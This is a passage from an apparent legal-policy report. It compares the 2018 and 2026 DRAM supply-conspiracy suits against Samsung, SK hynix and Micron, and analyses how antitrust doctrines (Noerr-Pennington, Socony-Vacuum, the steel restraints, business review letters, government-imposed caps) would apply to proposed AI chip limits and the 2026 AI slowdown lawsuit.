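The plaintiffs in the 2018 supply suit had bought phones, computers and other devices containing DRAM. They alleged that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which together controlled about 96 percent of the DRAM market, had "conspired in plain sight" to restrict supply.

According to the complaint, Samsung, Micron and SK hynix had competed so hard for market share that the price of a DRAM chip fell from $2.50 to $1.00 between 2014 and 2016. Samsung tried to stop the decline in late 2015 by stockpiling chips, but its rivals did not join in and prices kept falling. Samsung held back output again in the third quarter of 2016, and this time Micron and SK hynix followed in the next quarter.

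The companies still increased memory supply, but by 15 to 20 percent, while they expected demand to grow by 20 to 25 percent. At the midpoints, supply would be about 4 percent short after a year. The plaintiffs say this raised prices by 350 percent. With a demand elasticity near 1, the long-run figure used earlier for DRAM, a shortfall of that size would raise prices by only a few percent. Either buyers were far less able to cut back in the short term than this elasticity implies, or something else also drove up prices.

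White first dismissed the suit on 3 September 2019, according to Simpson Thacher (2022), the law firm that represented Micron. One problem was that the plaintiffs had not shown that they, rather than the device makers, had borne the cost of expensive memory. They amended their complaint to allege that DRAM made up 5 to 25 percent of the devices' component cost and that device prices moved with DRAM prices. In November 2020, White accepted that this solved the problem, but he still found no plausible conspiracy and dismissed the federal claim for good.

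The Ninth Circuit affirmed in *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (Bencivengo, 2022) on 7 March 2022. No one disputed on appeal that the companies had acted in parallel, so the court had to decide whether any of eight alleged plus factors, separately or together, suggested that they had first agreed to do so.

#### Sacrificed profits

The plaintiffs' most direct argument was that the cuts made no commercial sense without an agreement. They calculated that Samsung lost $47 million in immediate profit and 5 percent of market share by going first in 2016. By their estimate, Micron then gave up $30 million and SK hynix $27 million by slowing down when they could have taken Samsung's customers.

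Bencivengo found that the companies risked too little by cutting production to imply an agreement. Samsung had already tried a cut alone in 2015 and was still the market leader afterwards, so going first could not have been very risky. Micron and SK hynix waited a quarter before following, which is consistent with firms watching the leader and then deciding. Following also made financial sense, because earlier fights over market share had lowered prices for everyone. After the cuts, all three earned record revenues.

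The figures are similar to those in the example above, where the smaller makers also give up profit by following the cut but still end up ahead. After prices have fallen by more than half, a maker might well spend $47 million to find out whether its rivals also want to end the price war.

Under this reasoning, the more money the companies made by restricting supply in parallel, the easier it was to explain their conduct without an agreement, which weakens buyers' claims. White openly accepted this. Another court had suggested that a seller acts against its own interest by cutting supply while demand rises, but White disagreed because a few firms that share a market can all profit from doing so.

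#### Investment cuts and public statements

The plaintiffs also pointed to reduced spending on new capacity. In April 2016, Samsung and then SK hynix said on earnings calls that industry investment would fall that year, and in May Micron's chief executive called the news "relatively encouraging". To count as a plus factor under *Twombly*, the change had to be complex, unprecedented and hard to explain without an agreement. Bencivengo found that it was simple to carry out and easily explained by the steep fall in DRAM prices, which lasted until May 2016.

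Several public statements sounded like invitations to coordinate. In March 2016 Micron's chief executive said the company would be foolish to be the first to take capacity off the market. Samsung later told investors that it wanted to maximise profits rather than increase its market share. But executives usually said such things when analysts asked about supply, and they would probably have given similar answers without a conspiracy. White noticed that Micron often stressed how little it knew about its rivals' plans, and one of its representatives said he would love to say competitors had "sent us a memo".

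A Samsung executive had also allegedly told a colleague to leak a coming price increase to an industry analyst. The court gave this no weight because the alleged conspiracy concerned output and the plaintiffs did not allege that Micron or SK hynix had seen the leak and acted on it. Without such a response, the leak was only Samsung's own conduct, even if it was a deliberate signal.

#### Meetings, timing and market structure

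The companies attended the same trade association meetings several times a year, and a confidential witness said people there could talk to competitors about future volumes. White replied that being able to discuss volumes does not show that anyone did. The plaintiffs could not identify who had told what to whom, or when. They also cited market research firms that interviewed the companies and circulated reports on industry trends, but did not allege that the companies controlled the reports' contents.

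The start and end of the price rise were also ambiguous evidence of a conspiracy. Prices began to fall in 2018, after China's competition authority investigated the companies and reached an understanding with Samsung. The plaintiffs took this as a sign that a conspiracy was breaking up under pressure. Bencivengo thought it just as likely that Samsung had increased production for its own reasons or because of the understanding with China, and that the others had again followed.

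The 96 percent market share did not help the plaintiffs much either, because having only three firms makes both collusion and conscious parallelism easier. According to the complaint, there were eleven DRAM makers in 2012.

#### The earlier convictions

The criminal convictions from the 2000s were the only plus factor that favoured the plaintiffs. They alleged that the DRAM makers had met in autumn 2001 and agreed to cut production, much as in the new case. Three people involved in the earlier scheme still worked at SK hynix, and one still worked at Micron. Bencivengo accepted that this history made a second conspiracy somewhat more likely, but held that one factor weakly favouring the plaintiffs could not justify discovery.

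White saw another limit to this evidence. The earlier cartel operated in a more competitive market, so its members needed explicit arrangements to make each other comply. With three firms left, they could achieve more by watching one another. Although an old conviction shows that a company was once willing to collude, it is weaker evidence that the company still needs to collude.

In May 2022 the full Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider the antitrust suit against the chipmakers, according to O'Melveny's *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (2022). O'Melveny, which represented Samsung, adds in *Making History* that companies and individuals who had bought DRAM directly then dropped their own appeal.

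### The 2026 supply suit

On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses from five states sued the same three companies. Their complaint called the companies "DRAM oligopolists" and alleged that they had cut production simultaneously, according to MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026). The plaintiffs say the three took more than 91 percent of global DRAM revenue by the third quarter of 2025.

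The alleged restriction began in late 2022 and affected conventional DRAM, not HBM. The plaintiffs say the companies first cut production, then moved capacity to HBM, and in 2025 announced that they would wind down DDR4, a generation of conventional memory still in wide use. The plaintiffs put the price increase at 697 percent over 18 months, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026). TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit Over Alleged DRAM Supply* (2026) reported an increase of about 700 percent, but over four years.

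In September, the companies asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron move to dismiss US DRAM price-fixing claims* (2026) reported their argument that the plaintiffs were recycling claims the Ninth Circuit had already rejected. Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed* quotes them as calling the suit a "repackaged version" of the old one. Judge Noël Wise disagreed and denied the motion on 14 November.

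#### What the judge accepted

Wise first found that the companies had plausibly acted in parallel, although they had not all moved together. SK hynix and Micron announced production cuts within three weeks of each other in late 2022. Samsung waited about four and a half months, until 7 April 2023. In 2016, by contrast, Samsung had gone first and the others had followed.

Wise then identified several moves that seemed too risky for a company to make without knowing what its rivals would do. All three companies had allegedly signed long-term contracts committing their HBM supply, while Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused long-term contracts to major buyers of conventional DRAM. In December 2025, Micron announced it would close Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer memory brand. None of the three meaningfully expanded conventional capacity despite record prices. LitNews reports that Wise thought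 these were moves that "no reasonable firm would make without a prior agreement", at least as the case stood before discovery.

Samsung and Micron had also allegedly delayed or halted new chip factories. Wise compared this to a 1990 Ninth Circuit decision about oil refineries, which observed that a company cannot readily reverse a change in refinery capacity. "Follow the leader" depends on being able to reverse a cut if rivals do not follow. A maker that slows production for a quarter can speed up again, but one that delays a factory may lack the capacity to match its rivals when they expand.

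The plaintiffs alleged that all three companies decided to stop making DDR4 within the same quarter. The companies answered that they had stopped on different timelines and had feared Chinese competition. Wise noted that the complaint did not include the explanation about Chinese competition. She was testing the plaintiffs' allegations at this stage, so the companies could not add facts of their own. They will be able to offer evidence for that explanation later, and it may then carry more weight.

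The strongest single allegation was that in January 2026 all three companies adopted nearly identical questions for vetting customers. The companies attributed their conduct to booming demand for AI, but Wise observed that the boom had begun years before the vetting. She also rejected their argument that the plaintiffs had to show the companies had actually exchanged the questions, because that would have required the direct evidence that plus factors are meant to replace.

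Similar questionnaires could still have an innocent explanation. Suppliers facing the same shortage may want to know the same things about their customers, and a customer that buys from two suppliers can pass one's questionnaire to the other. But closely similar wording is harder to explain by market conditions than similar decisions about output.

#### What the judge gave no weight

Wise agreed with the companies that the shift to HBM, taken alone, did not suggest a conspiracy. According to the complaint itself, HBM was already more profitable when the shift began, so each company had an obvious reason to make more of it. The contracts became suspicious only when considered with the companies' refusal to make similar commitments to other buyers.

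The allegations about DDR3, an older generation of memory, failed because Micron had kept making it, so the manufacturers had not all stopped production.

Public statements to investors did not distinguish the case from the earlier one. The plaintiffs said more about industry conferences than the earlier plaintiffs had, but Wise declined to rely on this because the 2022 ruling gives such evidence almost no weight unless a plaintiff can identify what the companies exchanged. She treated the market's concentration as neutral.

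#### What remains to be proved

The ruling means only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit against Micron, Samsung* notes that the companies have not been found guilty. It also quotes Wise comparing the chipmakers to "hawks flying in formation". White had written in the earlier case that companies in such markets watch each other like hawks.

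The companies must answer the complaint by 7 December 2026, and the first case management conference is set for 12 January 2027. The plaintiffs will need stronger evidence than they have now to get past summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. That evidence must tend to rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently.

### How the two rulings compare

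Wise had to follow the 2022 decision, so both rulings use the same test. The comparison below draws on Bencivengo's opinion, White's order and LitNews' account of the 2026 ruling.

| Issue | 2018 supply suit | 2026 supply suit |
|---|---|---|
| Combined market share | About 96 percent | More than 91 percent of revenue |
| Main restriction alleged | Supply grew more slowly than demand | Production cuts, then failure to expand conventional DRAM |
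| Order of the first cuts | Samsung, then the other two a quarter later | SK hynix and Micron, then Samsung about four and a half months later |
| Moves against self-interest | Short-term losses of $47 million, $30 million and $27 million; not risky enough | HBM commitments with refused DRAM contracts, Crucial closure and delayed factories; plausibly too risky without an agreement |
| Other matching conduct | Lower investment; explained by falling prices | DDR4 exit and near-identical customer vetting; both supported the claim |
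| Statements to investors | No support | No support |
| Trade meetings | No support | Not relied on |
| Concentrated market | Consistent with either explanation | Neutral |
| Result | Dismissed; affirmed in March 2022 | Motion to dismiss denied in November 2026; nothing proved |

The 2026 plaintiffs got further because they could point to commitments that would be costly to undo and to conduct that matched in unexpected detail. A larger price increase does not explain the difference, since high prices alone are not evidence of an agreement.

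The difference between the cases is small, however. Micron alone decided to close Crucial, and a company could reasonably close a consumer business to concentrate on larger customers. The price collapse before 2016 may also make a memory maker hesitate to build factories during a boom. Discovery would have to test whether those explanations are true, and the companies could still win the 2026 suit.

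### Slowing AI chips before a cap exists

Suppose SK hynix announces that it will hold HBM output at this year's level while governments negotiate an AI chip cap. Samsung and Micron see the announcement, watch prices rise and hold their own output steady from the next quarter. Without other evidence, this would closely resemble what happened in 2016, and the 2022 ruling would probably protect all three companies from a Section 1 claim.

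A slowdown for safety reasons could be harder to defend than one for profit. Courts accepted the 2016 cuts as independent partly because the cuts made the companies richer. A company that gives up HBM sales to reduce the danger from AI achieves little if its rivals fill the gap, and it also loses customers. Its decision may make sense only if it expects the others to slow down too, which suggests a prior agreement under the Ninth Circuit's test.

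The direction of the change would also matter. Wise gave no weight to the move into HBM by itself because HBM was more profitable. If all three makers moved out of HBM during an AI boom, they could not give that explanation, although each could still cite an independent reason, such as fear of liability for misuse of its chips. A company would be in a better position if its records showed that it had decided before learning its rivals' plans and was prepared to go ahead whatever they did.

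Temporary production cuts carry less antitrust risk than lasting ones. A company might run a factory below capacity for a quarter without any assurance from its rivals, because that is easy to reverse. People who want a credible pause would prefer that chipmakers cancel factories, since they could not then resume production at once. But because a cancellation is hard to reverse, a plaintiff could more easily argue that no company would have cancelled alone.

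Chipmakers would also need to be careful when screening buyers. A chipmaker might reasonably ask customers whether they intend to train very large AI models. But if three chipmakers introduced nearly identical questionnaires in the same month, a plaintiff could quote Wise's ruling on customer vetting almost word for word. Questionnaires that each company wrote separately, at different times, would be much weaker evidence of an agreement.

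Conditional promises carry even more legal risk. White noted that one could treat a price increase as an offer that rivals accept by raising their own prices, though courts generally require something more explicit. If Micron publicly promised to stop expanding HBM production as soon as Samsung and SK hynix did, and both then made matching announcements, that would come closer to an explicit agreement than anything in the 2018 suit.

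Chipmakers could still face antitrust liability if they acted through an intermediary, such as a nonprofit that collected a separate pledge from each company to limit output. Lawyers call this kind of arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and the guitar case covers it. Courts examine the agreements between the central party and each company separately from any agreement among the companies themselves. There might be no agreement among rivals if each chipmaker signed independently, but if each signed on the understanding that the others would too, the pledges could amount to an output limit among competitors, which is illegal under the per se rule.

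Meetings about AI safety are lawful, and attendance alone would prove very little, but what people say there could create risk. If the minutes showed that each company had disclosed its planned HBM output for the next year, they would provide the detail missing from both DRAM suits. A written promise to hold output down would be direct evidence of an agreement, so the plaintiffs would no longer need plus factors.

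## Lobbying for a cap and voluntary limits made at a government's request

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron may not agree among themselves to limit HBM output, but they could lawfully sign a joint letter asking Congress to impose that limit. American antitrust law allows competitors to lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would end competition between them.

The protection covers only the companies' lobbying. If officials respond by asking the companies to cut output voluntarily, that does not make the cut legal. The Supreme Court settled this in 1940 in a case about gasoline, and steel producers faced the same problem in the 1970s. The issue arose again in 2026, when the leaders of several AI companies publicly discussed slowing AI development.

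### The Noerr-Pennington doctrine

The rule that protects joint lobbying takes its name from two Supreme Court cases. In the first, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a group of eastern railroads was losing long-distance freight to truckers, so it hired a public relations firm to turn voters and lawmakers against heavy trucks. The firm circulated material that appeared to come from independent civic groups. The campaign helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads.

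The truckers sued under the Sherman Act and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that representative government depends on people being able to tell officials what they want, and that Congress had passed the Sherman Act to regulate business, not politics. Banning joint lobbying would also have raised constitutional doubts, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. The railroads' selfish motive and deceptive publicity did not change the result.

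*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the rule to lobbying of executive officials. A small coal company alleged that the miners' union and the large coal producers had together persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage, too high for small mines to afford, for companies selling coal to a federal power agency. The Court held that this lobbying was lawful even if it was meant to eliminate competition, and that the small company could not recover damages for the Secretary's decision.

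Chipmakers could therefore lobby for a cap to make money from it. In the earlier example, a 30 percent cut in output added about $2.7 billion to their combined annual profit. Their lobbying would be legal even if they publicly cited the dangers of AI but cared only about the money. If the government imposed the cap, customers could not sue the companies for lobbying for it.

This protection does not cover "sham" petitions, in which a company uses the government process itself to hurt a competitor and does not care about the outcome. A chipmaker that filed one groundless objection after another to a rival's building permits, only to delay the rival's factory, could lose its protection. Under *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), a lawsuit is a sham only if it is so baseless that no reasonable litigant could expect to succeed and the company brought it to interfere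 with a competitor through the process. Chipmakers that lobby for a cap because they want one are not engaged in a sham, however much they would profit.

### Where the protection ends

In 1983, roughly a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in the criminal courts of Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. The city gave in within weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se. Unlike the railroads in *Noerr*, which wanted the government to restrain their competitors, the lawyers restrained trade themselves to get the law they wanted.

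HBM makers would face the same problem if they agreed to freeze output until Congress voted on a cap. They could lawfully tell Congress that they supported the freeze, but the freeze itself would still be a private output limit. If Congress later passed a cap at the same level, they would still face antitrust exposure for the freeze unless the statute also covered earlier conduct.

The coal case involved both lawful lobbying and an agreement that could be illegal. Besides the approach to the Secretary, the small company alleged that the union had agreed with the large producers to impose the same wages on smaller mines, whether or not those mines could afford them. The Court refused to exempt that agreement from antitrust law. It also noted that a trial judge could admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helped to show the purpose of other conduct. A chip executive's email explaining why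 a cap would be good for margins could therefore be admitted in a case about a private output limit.

Companies are also less protected when they lobby a private body. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's meeting with recruits who voted against plastic conduit. Many state and local governments routinely adopted the association's code as law, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the association as a legislature. If the "Chip Producers Alliance" that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose were a private body, chipmakers could not count on immunity for pushing quotas through it, even if governments usually adopted its recommendations.

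A worldwide cap would also require lobbying in Seoul, Taipei and other capitals. American courts have disagreed on whether the doctrine covers petitions to foreign governments. A California district court refused to apply it to such petitions in *Occidental Petroleum v. Buttes Gas & Oil* (1971), but a federal appeals court did apply it in *Coastal States Marketing v. Hunt* (1983).

The prospect of a cap could change what counts as suspicious behaviour. If producers expected governments to base quotas on past output, each would have a reason to make more chips beforehand to get a larger quota. If three HBM makers all cut output during the negotiations, each would risk a smaller quota, and a plaintiff could argue that none would have done so without an agreement. But a company could reasonably decide on its own to delay a new factory if it thought the cap would leave the building idle.

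### United States v. Socony-Vacuum

Oil companies in the 1930s had much stronger official support for their scheme than a sympathetic remark from a minister. Oil from the East Texas field, discovered in 1930, had flooded the market, and prices collapsed during the Depression. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, a major New Deal law, let industries write codes of fair competition and exempted companies that followed an approved code from antitrust law. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, administered the petroleum code.

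Small independent refiners were a particular problem for the large companies. They had little storage, so they sold surplus gasoline, known in the trade as "distress gasoline", for whatever they could get. The amounts were modest, but the large companies supplied many Midwestern distributors under contracts that tied the price to the average on this spot market. Sales by a few small refiners therefore lowered the price of far more gasoline than they produced.

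In July 1934 Ickes wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice president of Socony-Vacuum who led an industry committee on stabilising the market, and asked for help ending price wars. Early in 1935 the large companies settled on a plan in which each chose one or more independent refiners as its "dancing partners" and took responsibility for buying their surplus at the going price. No written contract obliged anyone to buy, but the companies coordinated the purchases through regular meetings and calls. Spot prices rose that spring, and contract prices followed.

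The Supreme Court struck down the system of industry codes in a separate case in May 1935, but the companies kept buying into 1936. Federal prosecutors indicted them that year in Madison, Wisconsin, and a jury found them guilty in 1938. An appeals court ordered a new trial, but in May 1940 the Supreme Court reinstated the convictions of twelve companies and five individuals.

The companies argued that they had only removed a surplus that was distorting the market, and that federal officials had known about the buying and gone along with it. Justice William O. Douglas rejected both arguments. He held that an agreement to support prices was illegal per se, even if the companies never set a specific price and were trying to cure a real problem. Even if officials had "winked at" the programme, he wrote, "no immunity would have thereby been obtained". Congress required formal approval under the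 1933 act for an exemption, and the companies had not obtained it for their buying.

Douglas added that formal approval would have protected the oil companies only until the act expired in June 1935, and that each day of buying after that renewed the conspiracy. Chipmakers would face the same risk if their protection depended on a temporary emergency law or a treaty that one government could leave. They would need to know when that protection ended and stop coordinating before then.

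A modern defendant might have a better argument in a criminal case. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a company should be able to show that the responsible agency's regulations had misled it about what was criminal. A chipmaker with a clear assurance from the Justice Department could make a similar argument against prosecution. That argument would be much harder to make based on a general request from a commerce or security official, and it would not defeat a claim for damages by customers who had given no such assurance.

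### The steel restraints of 1968–1974

The steel case is closer to an AI chip cap because the government negotiated limits on quantity with producers in several countries. In the late 1960s, American steelmakers were losing sales to imports and lobbying Congress for mandatory quotas. The State Department preferred voluntary limits, and in 1968 it negotiated with Japanese and European producers, who sent letters to the Secretary of State promising to limit their steel shipments to the United States. Each group's limit was about 5.75 million tons in 1969, rising 5 percent a year until 1971. In 1972 the producers extended the arrangement to the end of 1974, with smaller annual increases.

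Consumers Union, the nonprofit that publishes *Consumer Reports*, sued the Secretary of State and steel producers in 1972. It argued that the producers were violating the Sherman Act and that the officials had no authority to arrange the limits. It then dropped the antitrust claim, so the courts never decided whether the producers had broken the law.

In *Consumers Union v. Rogers* (1973), Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled that the president's representatives could negotiate with foreign companies about their exports. But he wrote that the president could not exempt the arrangements from antitrust law, or give binding assurances that conduct his representatives had encouraged was legal under it. The appeals court upheld the ruling on negotiations in *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), reasoning that the producers' promises were not enforceable and so were not government regulation of trade. It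 set aside Gesell's statement on antitrust because Consumers Union had withdrawn that claim. The statement is therefore not binding precedent, though it is consistent with what Douglas had written about gasoline.

The appeals court reasoned that the State Department could arrange the steelmakers' limits without a statute because they were voluntary. But companies that limit sales voluntarily cannot easily claim that the government made them do it. Chipmakers would face the same difficulty if a government asked them for a voluntary freeze. If the government leaves them more freedom so that it can avoid passing a law, they will find it harder to rely on its authority in court.

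Congress then protected the steelmakers through Section 607 of the Trade Act of 1974. It freed them from damages, penalties and other sanctions under federal antitrust law and similar state laws for negotiating or carrying out the steel arrangements. An arrangement qualified only if it began before the act became law, at the request of the Secretary of State or a delegate, and ended by 1 January 1975. President Ford signed the act on 3 January 1975, so it protected only past conduct.

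Congress may have passed the statute simply to end the uncertainty, so it does not prove that the restraints were illegal. But by then the companies had restricted sales for six years without knowing whether they would owe treble damages. Chipmakers that froze output at a president's request would have to hope for similar help from a later Congress. That Congress might have a different majority and hear complaints from companies that had overpaid for chips.

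### The AI slowdown dispute of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On its own, such a request is protected lobbying.

The legal dispute began with an essay that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published on 12 September. Under its plan, which he later summarised in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would work together to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Amodei thought companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver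 for some of their safety conversations.

Sam Altman of OpenAI took a different view, saying two days after the essay appeared that the company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that this sequence is central to the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*.

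#### The complaint

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in a federal court in California on 18 September. They accuse the companies of violating Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want treble damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. They pay for AI subscriptions and hope to represent other subscribers across the country, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

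The plaintiffs say that most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably to Amodei's essay. They treat the essay as an offer and the responses as acceptance, and describe the companies' agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint relies on executives' statements and press reports, and contains no leaked emails or minutes. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

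The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That concession closely follows the Noerr-Pennington doctrine and leaves the court with the narrow question of whether the companies also agreed among themselves to slow down before any government required it.

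The public statements alone are weak evidence of such an agreement. An executive can agree with an essay that the industry should slow down without promising to delay a product. Part of Amodei's plan also called for governments to act, and supporting that part is lobbying. Lehane's remark about working with rivals may be more useful to the plaintiffs because it refers to actual contacts. But companies can work together on safety tests without discussing release dates, so the plaintiffs will need to show what the contacts covered.

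The complaint uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. The request was a petition to the government, so it cannot be the violation. Under the coal ruling, a judge could still admit it to show the purpose of a separate agreement, but it is weak evidence that such an agreement existed. A cautious company might ask for a waiver before starting conversations it thinks may be illegal. The plaintiffs' stronger legal argument is that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption and no agency ordered the conduct.

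#### Whether a safety agreement could be lawful

Courts have not decided how antitrust law applies to an agreement to slow AI, even a proven one. Three months before the suit, Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a formal pause as a bare output limit and condemn it per se. Commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties for defection make a pause credible, but they would also help to prove an agreement and its terms.

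Felstead compares versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others pause work on similar models. The antitrust risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, and highest if the companies make a formal pact. A version in which each company contracts separately with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop its rivals' work.

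A safety justification might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead sees some room to distinguish frontier AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were neither buyers nor sellers, and a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause with a clear trigger.

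This argument would be weaker for chipmakers than for AI developers. A court could see a pause on an untested model as a decision about whether one product is safe to sell. HBM chips are not dangerous in themselves, and most would go into systems that the chipmakers do not control. An agreement to make fewer of them looks like the ordinary output limit that the per se rule was meant to prohibit.

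#### A waiver, guidance or a statute

Federal officials were skeptical of the waiver idea. On 15 September, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar objection to the administration and describes the exemption companies sought as broad.

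That objection is especially strong against a chip cap, which would raise prices and could freeze market shares, but it does not show that the danger from AI is invented. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks without one.

Congress had come closer to an exemption than these reactions suggest. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. The exemption had not become law when the subscribers sued in September.

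Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies and favours a narrow mechanism for safety work, with conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures already allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

The disagreement depends partly on what companies want to do together. Agency guidance could reassure them about sharing test methods or reports of dangerous model behaviour, which need not affect output. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and Felstead wants them to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. But guidance does not bind courts, and it would be a weak basis for a lasting limit on chip production. A White House waiver would not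 solve the problem either, because the administration could decline to prosecute but only Congress could take away private buyers' right to sue.

The White House did persuade companies to accept some voluntary terms. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Promises to improve a company's own oversight carry little antitrust risk. If the president had instead asked chipmakers as a group to hold output steady, and they had agreed, their position would have resembled that of the oil companies in 1935.

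By November Amodei was proposing legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Anthropic also took first steps that he described as voluntary and unilateral. Both are legally safer than a pact among companies, because a company may limit itself and companies may lobby together for a law. Felstead considers a binding statute the least likely solution in the near term but the cleanest, because a company that obeys a legal duty to stop is not conspiring with its rivals.

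### Business review letters

Before acting, a company can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for a business review letter by describing the proposed conduct in writing and supplying the relevant documents. The Division may reply that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan, that it might challenge it, or that it will not give a view. It does not review conduct that has already begun, and it normally publishes both the request and its reply.

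The Division used this procedure in July 2020 for six drug companies that wanted to share information about manufacturing antibody treatments for COVID-19. The companies planned to increase production and promised not to exchange information on prices or production costs. The Division said it did not intend to challenge them.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division is very unlikely to approve an agreement among chipmakers that only limits output, which it would normally prosecute as a crime. It might be more receptive to a shared system for tracking chips, especially if each company reported its figures to an independent auditor and could not see its rivals' figures.

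A favourable letter gives limited protection. It states the Division's intentions only as of the day it is issued, and the Division can still sue later. According to its regulations, the Division has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared after full and truthful disclosure. That record is valuable to an executive worried about prison, but the letter does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general, foreign authorities or private plaintiffs.

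Even if the Division cleared a plan by the three HBM makers to hold next year's output at this year's level, a server company that paid more for memory could still sue them for treble damages. The Division's letter would not be a defence, and the makers' request for it would give the server company a written description of the agreement.

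## Caps imposed by government order

Section 1 forbids only agreements, so chipmakers are much safer obeying a government's production limit than agreeing among themselves to limit production at its request. They lose some of that safety if they help set the quotas.

Companies that cooperate under a government cap may need a defence against antitrust claims, and the defence available depends on which government imposed the cap. The Supreme Court has recognised an immunity for restraints imposed by US states, but that immunity does not cover federal limits. Under a federal cap, companies would need an exemption from Congress or a court ruling that the federal scheme displaces antitrust law.

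### Orders and agreements

In June 1980, voters in Berkeley, California, approved rent control for about 23,000 homes. The law froze rents at their May 1980 levels. Landlords could then raise them only if the city's Rent Stabilization Board made a general yearly adjustment or granted an individual petition. Landlords who charged too much risked fines, lawsuits from tenants and, for wilful violations, criminal penalties. A group of landlords challenged the law, arguing among other things that it fixed prices across the city.

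Landlords who challenged Berkeley's rent ceilings lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986). Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the landlords would have violated the Sherman Act if they had joined together to hold rents down, even out of concern for their tenants, and that such a cartel would have affected rents in much the same way as the ceilings. But the city had imposed the ceilings "to the exclusion of private control". Competitors that obey the same law have not, by doing so, made an agreement with the government or with each other.

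The landlords' right to petition the board did not change this, because the board could refuse. A chipmaker could likewise ask a regulator for a larger quota without making the regulator's decision an agreement.

The Berkeley case challenged the law itself, and nobody sought damages from landlords who had obeyed it. But the same reasoning would protect those landlords, since a Section 1 violation requires an agreement. The reasoning should also apply to a federal order, because it depends on what counts as an agreement, not on which government gave the order.

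Marshall also warned that even where officials appear to control prices completely, their control may be a "gauzy cloak" for a private conspiracy. Berkeley's landlords clearly had not arranged the rent control, because they were suing to end it. Chipmakers might face more suspicion, since a cap could raise their profits. However, the Supreme Court later made it harder to question the motives behind an official decision. In *Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), it held that a city's billboard restrictions kept their antitrust immunity even though officials had allegedly conspired with the company that benefited.

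### Rules that let companies set the terms

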